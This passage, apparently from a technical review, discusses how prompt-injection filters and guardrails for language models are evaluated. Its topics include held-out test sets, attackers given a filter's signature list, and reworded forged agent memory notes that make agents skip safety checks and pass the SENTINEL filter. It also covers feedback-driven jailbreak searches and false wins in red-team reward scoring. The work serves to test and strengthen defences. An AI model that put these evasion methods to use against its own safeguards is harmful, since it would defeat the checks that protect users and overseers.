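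This makes testing on held-out data a weaker safeguard. Developers often take that data from the same dataset they train on, so it shares a source, a format and often a style with the training texts. Fomin did not test Qwen3Guard, so this mechanism is only a possible explanation for its fall.

### A perfect score on the developer's own test

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) gives an example where the cause is easier to see. The paper, first published in April, describes detectors for prompt-shield, an open-source filter. One detector looks for changes in writing style, on the theory that an indirect injection adds a second author to a document. It compares neighbouring stretches of text on nine features, including sentence length and the share of capital letters, and flags the document if the difference is large enough.

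The results use F1, which combines recall, the share of attacks that the filter catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the filter catches every attack and raises no false alarms, and 0 if it catches nothing.

Munirathinam first tested the style detector on 80 documents built with knowledge of what it measures. The attacks were obvious, with commands in capital letters in the middle of calm business prose, and F1 was 1.000. A revision in July 2026 added a test on 50 new documents, 30 of which contained an attack written in the same tone as the surrounding text. Munirathinam describes the new documents as generated from language-model templates, although a script assembled them by filling gaps in handwritten templates. The style detector caught none of the 30 attacks, so its F1 was 0.000.

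The combined engine, which adds pattern matching and a detector for reworded versions of known attacks, caught 22 of the 30 attacks and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. Its recall was 22/30, or 0.733, and its precision was 22/24, or 0.917, for an F1 of 0.815.

The 1.000 in the first test is the combined score of the style detector and 26 pattern-matching detectors, while the 0.000 is the style detector's score alone. The pattern-matching detectors caught 24 of the 30 attacks in the first test without the style detector, and Munirathinam reports no score for the style detector alone on those documents. The fairer comparison is between the two combined results, where F1 fell from 1.000 to 0.815.

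The second result shows that a filter shouldn't depend on the style detector alone. Munirathinam takes it as support for combining different kinds of detector, but on these documents the engine would have made the same 22 catches without the style detector. By itself, the style detector raised two false alarms, as many as the whole engine did.

The F1 of 0.815 also depends on how many clean documents the test contains, because F1 does not count clean documents that pass correctly. If the engine screened the same 30 attacks among 2,000 clean documents and still raised false alarms on 10% of those documents, it would raise 200 false alarms alongside its 22 catches, and F1 would drop to 0.17. The test is also small, and its 30 attacks come from only eight templates, so they are less informative than 30 separately written attacks would be.

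*GuardNet* (2026) reports the same pair of scores for another filter, the injection detector ProtectAI v2. Its F1 was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection that the paper treats as new to this filter. *GuardNet* concludes that the filter had memorised its earlier test, but the type of prompt may also explain the low score. The harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are plain requests, such as to write a phishing email, and don't try to override anyone's instructions. An injection detector could miss all of them because it isn't designed to detect such requests.

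### What a fixed test set can measure

A fixed set works well for comparing two filters, or two versions of one filter, because both are tested on the same texts. It can also confirm that a filter still blocks attacks it blocked before. An overall detection rate is harder to interpret because it depends on which attacks the set contains. Munirathinam ran prompt-shield's pattern matching alone on three outside collections that had played no part in its design. The pattern matching caught 64%, 55% and 85% of the attacks in them. It averaged about 92% on attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 37% on subtler ones hidden in other text. The filter's owner would learn much more from rates for each type of attack than from a single average.

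Testers can use a language model to check whether a filter has learned a kind of attack or only the wording in the test set. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) did this in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* for eleven injection filters tested on legal contracts. They had a leading model write new payloads without seeing the original ones or any information about the filters. Most filters did about as well on the new payloads as on the originals, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did far worse. Both had mainly been catching one kind of instruction, which told the reviewing model to leave something out. In a related test, that kind of instruction accounted for 28 of ProtectAI v1's 29 catches.

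The test texts also need to resemble what the filter will read in use. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four payloads written as ordinary prompt injections when it was given each payload on its own. When Heimann and colleagues inserted them into contracts, it flagged 2% of the contracts. Other filters produced false positives, and one flagged 92% of 683 commercial contracts with no attack added.

Repairs to a filter can make a fixed set of test prompts less useful over time. When Shire and Kim trained their filters on extra harmless prompts that resembled attacks, over-blocking almost disappeared on test prompts written in a similar way but remained high on harmless prompts from public collections. Someone who tested only on the first set would have concluded that the problem was solved.

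A fixed set of prompts can't measure how often a determined attacker gets through, because such an attacker uses the filter's verdicts or scores to decide what to send next. In the test on Vicuna, o3 let through about 1% of TAP's 417 prompts. That is an excellent detection rate, but it still leaves an attacker with about four prompts to try again or build on.

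## What changes when the attacker knows the filter

Cor E showed Haiku the names of Sentinel's signatures so that it would write attacks outside them. Such a list can increase escapes by keeping the attacker model from wasting payloads on techniques the filter already covers, or by helping it reword a covered technique so that the filter misses it. The repair depends on which happened. If the model found an uncovered technique, the filter needs a new signature, but if it reworded a covered one, the existing signature is too narrow.

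### Fewer wasted payloads or better evasion

Suppose that a filter passes 2% of payloads that use a covered technique and 20% of those that use an uncovered one. (These rates are invented.) If an attacker writes n payloads and a share c of them use covered techniques, the expected number of escapes is

E = n × [c × p_c + (1 − c) × p_u]

where p_c is the escape rate for covered techniques and p_u the rate for uncovered ones. Without the list, suppose the model writes seven covered payloads and three uncovered ones. It can expect 7 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.74 escapes. With the list, it writes one covered payload and nine uncovered ones, and can expect 0.02 + 9 × 0.20 = 1.82. The number of escapes more than doubles, although the model is no better at getting either kind of payload past the filter.

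Now suppose that the list also teaches the model to evade known signatures, so that 10% of covered payloads escape instead of 2%:

| Payloads | Covered techniques escape 2% of the time | Covered techniques escape 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 covered, 3 uncovered | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| 1 covered, 9 uncovered | 1.82 | 1.90 |

In the bottom row, the model is five times better at evading known signatures, but this adds only 0.08 escapes because only one payload uses a covered technique. A test that tells the attacker to avoid covered techniques, as Sentinel's does, is therefore a poor way to find out whether the signatures withstand rewording. To separate the two effects, the tester has to label each payload as covered or uncovered and report an escape rate for each group.

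Real filters also stop some kinds of attack much more often than others. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on dividing a limited number of attempts among attack methods, approximates the chance of success as the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that the attack passes the filter. In practice, uneven filtering changes how the methods rank, so an attacker who relies on results from before the filter was installed may choose the wrong ones.

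### A filter for agents' notes

An experiment from August 2026 tested the second effect, evasion of known rules, on a filter that checks the notes agents keep between steps of a task. The filter is also called SENTINEL, but it is unrelated to Cor E's firewall.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) introduced both the SENTINEL filter and the attack it is meant to stop. In the attack, someone who can write to an agent's notes adds a false entry implying that the agent has already done a safety check. The agent reads the entry and skips the check. In the paper's own tests, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time without a defence. SENTINEL reduced this to as little as 0%, with no false alarms on 326 harmless records.

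Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, rebuilt the part of SENTINEL that scores each note against five signals in its wording, including certain phrases, numerical claims and typical opening formats. They tested it on three agents, which added medical records, answered questions and made purchases. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the safety check when the false note was absent and skipped it when the note was present, so each success is a confirmed bypass.

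They started with handwritten notes. Some were obvious forgeries, and others avoided SENTINEL's signals:

| Model running the agent | Obvious notes, no filter | Obvious notes, SENTINEL | Reworded notes, no filter | Reworded notes, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| GPT-4o mini | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 |

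SENTINEL stopped every obvious note but gave no measurable protection against the reworded ones. Each set of 300 trials used five variants of the reworded note, run 20 times on each of the three agents. The repeated runs help measure how often the agents accept a note, but they test the filter on only five variants, because a fixed rule about wording gives the same result on the same text every time.

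Rahman and Kim then replaced the handwritten notes with an attacker model, testing it only on the medical-records agent. They gave the model SENTINEL's list of signals and asked for short notes that would convince the agent without triggering any of them. The model wrote eight notes at a time, learned whether SENTINEL had caught a note or the note had failed to convince the agent, and tried again. The search stopped once ten notes had passed the filter and made the agent skip its check.

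The attack success rate, defined here as the share of generated notes that worked, was 100% against GPT-4o mini, 77% against GPT-4o and 62% against Llama. All three rates were the same with SENTINEL as with no filter. Given the stopping rule, these rates correspond to 10 of 10, 10 of 13 and 10 of 16 notes.

Stopping at the tenth success inflates these rates, because the last note counted is always a success. The usual correction leaves that note out, which gives 9 of 12 (75%) for GPT-4o and 9 of 15 (60%) for Llama. The small samples are a bigger problem, because even without the stopping rule, 10 successes in 13 attempts would be compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 92%. Rahman and Kim therefore advise comparing the rates with each other instead of reading them as absolute figures.

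The comparison between filter and no filter is more reliable. Because the rates were equal, all 30 notes that convinced an agent must also have passed SENTINEL. If the notes were independent, the filter's pass rate for such notes would be above about 88%, at 95% confidence.

The attacker also first succeeded against each model within its first eight notes, before it had received any feedback, so it didn't need verdicts to get past the filter. It is less clear whether it needed the list, because Rahman and Kim did not run an attacker without it. The successful notes were ordinary sentences, and a model given no information about SENTINEL might also have written some of them. The obvious notes can't replace that test, because SENTINEL's developers had built it to catch that kind of forgery.

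The original paper describes SENTINEL as a pipeline with several layers, but Rahman and Kim say only that they reproduced its five-signal check, so the complete system might do better. They also propose a competing defence, which gives them an interest in SENTINEL's failure.

Still, adding more signals would probably not solve the problem. Rahman and Kim tested three styles of genuine note, one of which read like an audit log, and SENTINEL rejected the audit-style notes because they used the same words as forged ones. The agents lost about a third of their legitimate shortcuts as a result, though that figure depends on how many of the test notes were in that style. Rahman and Kim's own defence ignores the wording and keeps a protected log of the checks that the agent's code has actually run. The agent can skip a check only if the log shows that it has already run. This defence stopped all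 300 reworded attacks on each model. It wouldn't work for most input filters, because a typical jailbreak makes no factual claim that could be checked against a log.

### Tactics, past results and archives in the prompt

Testers have also prompted the attacker with tactics collected from people, results of earlier attempts and attacks that have already worked. Most of these tests targeted language models without an input filter, so their success rates don't apply to filters. The tests do show how much an attacker's output can depend on its prompt.

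Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, started with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics that earlier researchers collected from the internet. An existing method, WildTeaming, picks requests and tactics at random and tells an attacker model to combine them. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a small neural network that learns which combinations work.

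For each attempt, the network scores 500 random combinations. The best one goes into the attacker model's instructions, the attacker writes a prompt, and the target answers. LlamaGuard 2 judges the exchange, and the network updates its scores. The network's estimates include some randomness so that it keeps trying combinations it is unsure about. A setting controls how much, and the researchers compared a cautious version, which explores widely, with an aggressive one, which concentrates on what has worked. These are the shares of 10,000 attempts that succeeded:

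| Target | Random choice | Cautious network | Aggressive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The attacker model and its collection of requests and tactics stayed the same throughout. Better selection alone raised the success rate against Llama 3 70B fivefold, a real example of the first effect in the invented numbers above. However, LlamaGuard 2 was used both to train the network and to score the results, so the network may partly have learned to exploit LlamaGuard 2's mistakes.

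The extra successes were also less varied. Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive network's 4,500 successes used only 1,052 different requests, whereas random choice produced 876 successes from 864 different requests. The cautious network produced more successes than random choice, 1,552, and used more different requests, 1,321. A filter's owner might well prefer the cautious version, because four more examples of a known gap are less useful than one example of a new gap. A signature list further favors finding new gaps by steering the attacker away from everything already on record.

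The network's training carried over only partly to other targets. When Zymet and colleagues trained the aggressive version on Mistral 7B and used it on Llama 3 70B without further training, 25.4% of attempts succeeded. That is nearly three times the rate for random choice but well below the 45.0% the network reached after training on Llama itself.

An attacker can also learn from the results of its own earlier attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine configurations of a chatbot whose hidden instructions contained three secrets. One configuration had no defence, and another had an input filter that combined fixed patterns with a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote ten attacks per round and could draw on more than 40 strategies. After each round, it received the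 five best attacks and information about how the chatbot had responded in its prompt. It also learned from failed attacks. In one case, it worked out part of a rule it had not been shown when it found that the chatbot blocked requests containing a particular term but answered when it used a synonym.

A program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the hidden text it revealed, and a configuration counted as broken at 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets. None of the defended configurations had broken after 25 rounds. The input filter broke at round 39, earlier than the other defences that failed. But most of the defences seem to have been tested in only one long campaign each, so the order in which they broke could be partly luck.

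Deep and colleagues attribute the breakthroughs to an attacker that learns. They give examples in which a revised attack scored far higher than the one it was based on, but they didn't run an attacker without the record for comparison. Repeated attempts alone could explain much of the result. If every attack had a constant 0.3% chance of success, an attacker that learned nothing would still have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 390 attempts. Its scores would also show the long quiet period and sudden jump that Deep and colleagues describe.

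In its discussion, the paper claims complete disclosure in all nine configurations, but its results show no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two with an output filter. That filter blocked replies containing exact text from the hidden instructions, and the scoring program also looked for exact text, so both could have missed an encoded or reworded leak. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

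The best evidence that an attacker benefits from seeing earlier attacks comes from an older paper, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024). It kept an archive of prompts in a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells held the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, a program took a prompt from the archive and chose a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts were still weak. A language model then rewrote the prompt to fit the new cell. If a judge found that the new version drew a more harmful answer than the cell's current prompt, the new version replaced it.

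After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The archive holds only the best prompts found, so this figure is not comparable with those in the previous table, which cover all attempts. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran two other versions, and both did worse. One ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Attacks that worked in one category evidently gave the model useful starting points for others.

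This result doesn't show that a signature list would help, because the archive held successful attacks, while a signature list holds attacks that the filter catches. But a tester could borrow the idea of having a program choose the style, and have it assign a technique to each payload. The tester could then decide how many payloads use covered techniques, instead of relying on the model to follow a list. Samvelyan and colleagues give a similar reason for their design, because a model left to choose could neglect whole categories.

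A search over a fixed grid can miss an attack style that nobody listed, because the grid has no cell for it. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by grouping prompts by how similar their text is, with no categories set in advance. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original method for keeping only one prompt per cell. That limit would matter to someone repairing a filter, who needs several examples of a technique to see what they have in common.

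### When the attacker copies its prompt

Attacker models can also copy attacks from their prompts instead of writing new ones. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to write attacks. In early experiments, each with a single goal, they found that the model may learn to repeat an example attack from its prompt unless the training penalises repetition. A copy of a successful attack otherwise earns the same reward as a new one.

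In a filter test, the danger depends on what the examples are. The filter will catch a copy of a known signature, but a copy of a recent escape will probably get through until someone repairs the filter. Sentinel's multi-round mode runs this risk because it shows Haiku earlier escapes. Haiku isn't trained on the results, so Padmakumar and colleagues' finding doesn't apply to it directly, but any model can imitate what it has just read. A tester can guard against this by discarding near-copies before counting escapes. Samvelyan and colleagues similarly rejected rewritten prompts that shared too much wording with the original.

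Another remedy is to reward variety. Attackers trained only to succeed kept using the same few tactics, so Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave an attacker model its past attempts and rewarded it for attacks that both succeeded and differed from those attempts in style. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety, the attacks in one setup became more varied and worked better on goals that the model had not trained on. In another setup, training collapsed and the model could hardly attack at all.

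### Attackers with and without the list

No published test appears to compare the same attacker model with and without access to a filter's signature list. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defence that rewrites prompts. It distinguishes between attackers who don't know about the defence, those who know it exists and those who know its exact rule, but it tests only the first kind. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) leaves attackers who know the filtering rules to future work.

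Pal and colleagues came closest to testing an attacker who knows the filter when they gave some attackers their filter's list of permitted requests. An attacker can learn from that list what a harmless message looks like, whereas a signature list describes known attacks. They also published only lower bounds on the share of attacks that the filter blocked, so readers cannot calculate how much the list helped the attackers.

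Results from medical agents suggest that feedback can help an attacker more than knowledge of the defence. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes a defence that checks injected text against the patient's observations. Attacks that the researchers designed around its steps succeeded in 3–14% of cases, compared with 19–52% without the defence. An attacker model that was given no information about the defence but rewrote its text after each answer succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of attack also differed in method and the second was stronger even without the defence.

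A direct test would be fairly simple. The tester freezes the filter and has one attacker model write payloads from two prompts that are identical except that only one includes the list. A third prompt could include a list of the same length from an unrelated filter. If the model does as well with the unrelated list as with the real one, the benefit comes from the request for something unusual rather than from knowledge of this filter. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced each payload then labels it as covered or uncovered and checks whether each escape achieves its goal against a real model.

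The number of payloads depends on the difference that the tester wants to detect. Suppose that 10% escape without the list and 20% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% "power") at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196

or roughly 200 payloads. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 100 payloads in each group, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

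*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested whether a warning in the prompt made a small Qwen model less likely to obey an instruction planted in a text it had to summarise. The model obeyed the instruction in 20 of 144 trials without the warning and 18 of 144 with it. The sample was too small to show whether the warning helped, since these results are consistent with no effect, a drop of nine percentage points or a rise of six.

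The figure of 200 is also based on independent payloads, so it may be too low if the model writes them in batches, as Haiku does. If each batch has m payloads with a correlation of r between them, the tester has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For batches of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 380 payloads, or 38 batches.

This test would show whether giving the model the list leads to more escapes, but it would reveal little about evasion, because a model with the list would write few payloads that use covered techniques. To measure evasion, the tester could assign the same covered techniques to both groups and show only one group the stored phrases. Any difference in escapes would then come from better evasion. If the phrases raised the escape rate from 2% to 10%, about 140 payloads in each group would be enough to detect the increase.

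## A bank's guardrails: checking that reported bypasses are real

In a one-off test, wrongly scoring an attack as a success only inflates the count. If the attacker model also trains on its results, the mistake teaches it to write more attacks of that kind. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe how they dealt with this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They train an attacker model against guardrails for financial services, which check users' messages to a model and the model's replies. When they checked early results by hand, they found that the scores could overstate the number of confirmed bypasses. They don't report by how much, and they publish no success rate for attacks on the bank's guardrails.

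### How the attacker learns

The training loop has four parts. A goal generator writes each attack's aim and a criterion for success, much as Beutel and colleagues built their rewards from separate criteria for each goal. The attacker model writes several messages for each goal. The target is the application, including its guardrails. The scorer, or judge, gives the target's reply a compliance score c from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the target fully followed its policy, and a score below 0.25 counts as a successful attack.

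The scorer is a language model for some goals and a simple program for others. For example, a program checks whether an attack extracted the target's hidden instructions by looking for word-for-word overlaps with them.

Liu and colleagues started with a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b already modified to refuse less. This should avoid the problem Pal and colleagues had with attackers declining to write attacks. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. The loop scores all 48, drops near-duplicates, trains the attacker once on the rest and loads the new version for the next round. A run lasts 50 rounds, or 2,400 attacks.

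The reward for an attack is r = 1 − c. A reward of 0.3 could be excellent for a hard goal and poor for an easy one, so the loop compares each attack with the others for the same goal. This gives the attack's advantage:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that goal's attacks. Training makes the attacker more likely to write attacks with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. The 0.1 keeps tiny differences in reward from producing large advantages.

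If all 12 attacks get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from them, so Liu and colleagues leave such groups out of training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of scoring errors in reinforcement learning, reports that these groups are common even when the scorer makes no mistakes. A scorer that gives partial marks helps, because it can distinguish a flat refusal from a reply that makes some progress towards the goal.

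### Partial credit for passing an input filter

An input filter makes equal rewards more likely. Suppose it blocks three of four attacks and the model refuses the fourth. None of the attacks makes the target break its policy, so all four get a reward of 0, and the attacker gets no signal that one of them got past the filter.

For targets like this, Liu and colleagues give a blocked attack a compliance score of 1 and allow an intermediate score for an attack that passes the filter and draws a reply. The attacker gets a small reward for an attack like that and a much larger one for a confirmed bypass. If the intermediate score were 0.8 (an invented value) and three of four attacks were blocked, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 0.2. The attack that passed would have an advantage of 0.80 and the others −0.27, so the attacker would learn to write more attacks like the one that passed.

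A harmless message also passes the filter and gets a reply, so if the credit is too large, the attacker can earn it by asking ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues don't report the size of the credit or any results showing its effect. The specialist conversational targets in their paper had their check at the output, so the attacker needed no credit for passing an input filter.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) describes another way to avoid equal rewards. A second model compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates which is more promising, so two failed attacks can still get different rewards. But this reward depends on a model's estimate, whereas a tester can observe whether an attack passed a filter.

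### How a failed attack counts as a win

Some reported bypasses are false because the guardrail isn't working. It may be down when the attack arrives, or it may "fail open", meaning it lets everything through when it breaks. Any attack then appears to succeed.

Liu and colleagues treat an attempt as full compliance when the target's reply is empty or their software can't read the scorer's output. They then leave the attempt out of training and record it separately. Sentinel's script instead gives a failed call a score of 0.0. These rules alone don't catch a filter that fails open while the model behind it keeps working, because the reply then looks normal. To catch this, the tester needs a record of whether the filter ran.

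A reported bypass can also be false because the personal data is missing. In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker has to get a particular personal detail, such as a name or phone number, past a detector. It may disguise the detail, for instance by writing a name in unusual characters, but the detail has to remain recoverable. Leaving the detail out doesn't count as a bypass, because the detector has nothing to find. Changing one digit of a phone number doesn't count either, because the task is to hide the original number. The tester can check for omissions and changes automatically.

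A scorer can also mistake a refusal for a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents about the danger. A common scoring rule, which checks for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply, found none and counted the attack as a success.

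Using a language model as the judge may not solve this. Davis and colleagues had three small models answer the same yes-or-no question about whether a reply complied with the request. For an attack called I-GCG, the reported success rate was 6% with one model as the judge and 88% with another. Each model also guided its own run of the attack, so part of the gap could come from differences between the runs.

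The remaining cause is that the scorer credits the attacker for the wrong violation. In an invented example from Liu and colleagues, the goal is to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe, but the target gives out someone's email address and phone number. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't achieve the goal. If the scorer counts it as a win, the bank misjudges which policy the attacker can break, and the attacker learns that this kind of message works for recipes. The bank gives its scorers the success criterion for the chosen goal and instructs them to reject unrelated failures, but they can still make this mistake.

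Davis and colleagues propose a judge that could help with both refusals and wrong violations. It shows a language model only the reply and asks what request the reply would answer. Further calls check whether that reconstructed request matches the original, using similar decoys for comparison. For I-GCG, this reduced the gap between judging models from 82 percentage points to 12. But the judge also missed many real successes, because a harmful reply doesn't always reveal exactly what the user asked for.

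For training, missing a successful attack may be less serious than counting a failed one as a success. Gupta and Joshi review code-writing experiments in which wrongly accepted answers did somewhat more damage than wrongly rejected ones. But an owner who wants to know how many attacks get through needs a check that misses few of them.

The damage from false wins also depends on whether the attacker can cause them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random scoring errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may stop it from improving or make it worse. The attacker usually can't control when a guardrail goes down, but it can leave out a phone number in any attempt.

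In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Most of this evidence comes from models learning to solve maths problems, so it may not fully apply to attackers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested several kinds of scoring error and reports that a judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to how its errors will affect training.

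### What one false win does to the other attacks

Suppose that a goal has only four attacks, with compliance scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.377. The fourth attack's advantage is therefore

(0.9 − 0.25) / (0.377 + 0.1) = 1.36

Now suppose that a reviewer finds that the fourth attack was a false win and changes its compliance score to 1.0. Its reward drops to 0, and all four advantages change:

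| Attack | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.31 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.36 | 0 | −0.17 |

The false win also raised the group's average, which gave the third attack a negative advantage even though it had made a little progress. Training would have made the attacker less likely to write similar attacks. After the correction, the third attack has the highest advantage in the group.

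In the bank's groups of 12, a single false win has an even larger effect. If it gets a reward of 0.9 and the other 11 attacks get 0, its advantage is 2.37.

More attacks per goal give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as wins, and its mistakes are independent. If all 12 attacks for a goal fail, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a comparison of automatic judges with human labels, gives the example of an attack that tries up to 10,000 variants of each request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correcting for false wins.

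False wins can also affect later rounds. The goal generator switches to less specific goals as wins accumulate, so false wins could make it switch too early. Liu and colleagues also warn that it may repeat a goal that has earned credit for the wrong violation.

### Checking that the personal data is there

The bank's training loop gives the attacking model no credit if the required personal detail is missing. But it looks for a direct match, so it can reject a disguised detail that a person could still read. Liu and colleagues therefore compared several other ways to check.

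One method turns the attack into an image, extracts the text with a text-recognition model called GLM-OCR, and searches that text for the detail. Another uses Anthropic's language model Opus 4.8. The third uses Jev, a model from the start-up TypeSafe AI that returns a choice, a score or a probability instead of text. Jev has been in early access since 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference page that draws on the company's own material. Liu and colleagues also had stored results from an earlier language-model checker.

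Of the 2,000 cases, 800 came from the attacker and 1,200 were adapted from AdvPIIBench, a public collection. Only some cases contained the required detail, and some of the others contained a different piece of personal data as a distraction.

| Checker | Test cases | Rejected although the detail was there | Accepted although it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language model | 800 from the attacker | 11.0% | 13.5% |
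| GLM-OCR | 800 from the attacker | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 800 from the attacker | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Jev | 800 from the attacker | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| GLM-OCR | 1,200 public | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1,200 public | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Jev | 1,200 public | 2.0% | 1.5% |

If a checker accepts a detail that is missing, the attacker can earn credit for an attack that hides nothing. A checker can also reject a detail that is present, which denies credit to a valid attack. GLM-OCR did this in 19% of the attacker's valid cases, so it would have discouraged the attacker from using many of the disguises that the bank wanted to find.

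Jev had the best average accuracy on both sets, but its lead over Opus is too small to mean much. If half the cases in each set contained the detail, Jev made 22 errors on the attacker's cases and Opus made 26, while on the public cases Jev made 21 and Opus made 23. Jev was clearly faster, with a median of 0.18 seconds compared with 3.6 seconds for Opus, which matters in a loop that has to score thousands of attacks.

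### Choosing a judge for the target's replies

Judging a reply is harder, because no program can look up whether it violated a particular policy. The bank had many recorded exchanges that Opus had scored, and Liu and colleagues tested whether cheaper models would give the same verdicts. Besides Jev, they tried two models that the bank can run itself, Laya and CLM-8B. They tested Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters, before and after further training on 48,538 of Opus's verdicts. They used another 5,959 verdicts to set its threshold and 6,038 to test it.

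The table shows how closely each model matched Opus. AUC, precision and recall all treat Opus's verdicts as correct.

| Judge | AUC | Agreement with Opus | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.974 | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |
| Laya, before training | 0.596 | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Laya, after training | 0.971 | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| CLM-8B | 0.746 | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% |

Training clearly improved Laya, but the table doesn't show that Laya matches Opus better than Jev does. The share of a judge's test exchanges that Opus labelled as violations can be calculated from the judge's precision, recall and agreement. It is about 21% for both versions of Laya but 56% to 58% for Jev and CLM-8B, so those two must have been tested on a different mix of exchanges. Liu and colleagues don't say how many exchanges that mix contained. If Jev had the same error rates on a set with 21%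 violations, it would agree with Opus about 92% of the time, as often as the trained Laya.

Laya's score may also somewhat overstate its performance. The attacks in its test set were not in its training data, but they could come from the same runs as the training attacks and so resemble them. Jev's recall depends on its fixed threshold, and its high AUC suggests that it would catch more of Opus's violations with a lower one.

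Agreement with Opus is a poor measure of whether a judge would prevent false wins, because Opus produces them too. Laya learned from Opus's verdicts and may have learned its mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that several judges could agree almost unanimously and still contradict the human labels.

Liu and colleagues therefore looked for wins where Opus's explanation suggested that the violation was the wrong one, and found 274. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of these false wins, or 81.4%. Liu and colleagues didn't report results for Laya or CLM-8B on this set.

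A judge that rejected every win would score 100% on this test, so Jev's score should be compared with how often it rejects wins in general. In the other test, its recall was 66.5%, so it rejected 33.5% of the violations that Opus had credited. It rejected the known false wins more than twice as often, which suggests that it can distinguish them from other wins to some extent. But nobody has checked how many of the other wins it rejected were real. Liu and colleagues selected the 274 cases because Opus's explanations had revealed that the wins were false, so the cases may have been unusually easy to recognise and can't be used to estimate how common false wins are.

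In all of these tests, the judges scored recorded exchanges. The results don't show what would happen if Jev or Laya replaced Opus in training, because the attacker would adapt to the new judge and could find weaknesses that never appear in those exchanges. A more accurate judge may also help less than expected. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an answer checker that was far more accurate than its rival in advance tests improved the trained model's results by only 0.8 percentage points.

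To compare the two judges for the bank, Liu and colleagues would have to train several attackers from the same starting model, some with Opus as the judge and some with its possible replacement. Reviewers could then check a random sample of reported successes and failures from each group, without knowing which judge scored each attack.

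## Filters trained on generated attacks: DuoGuard and Constitutional Classifiers

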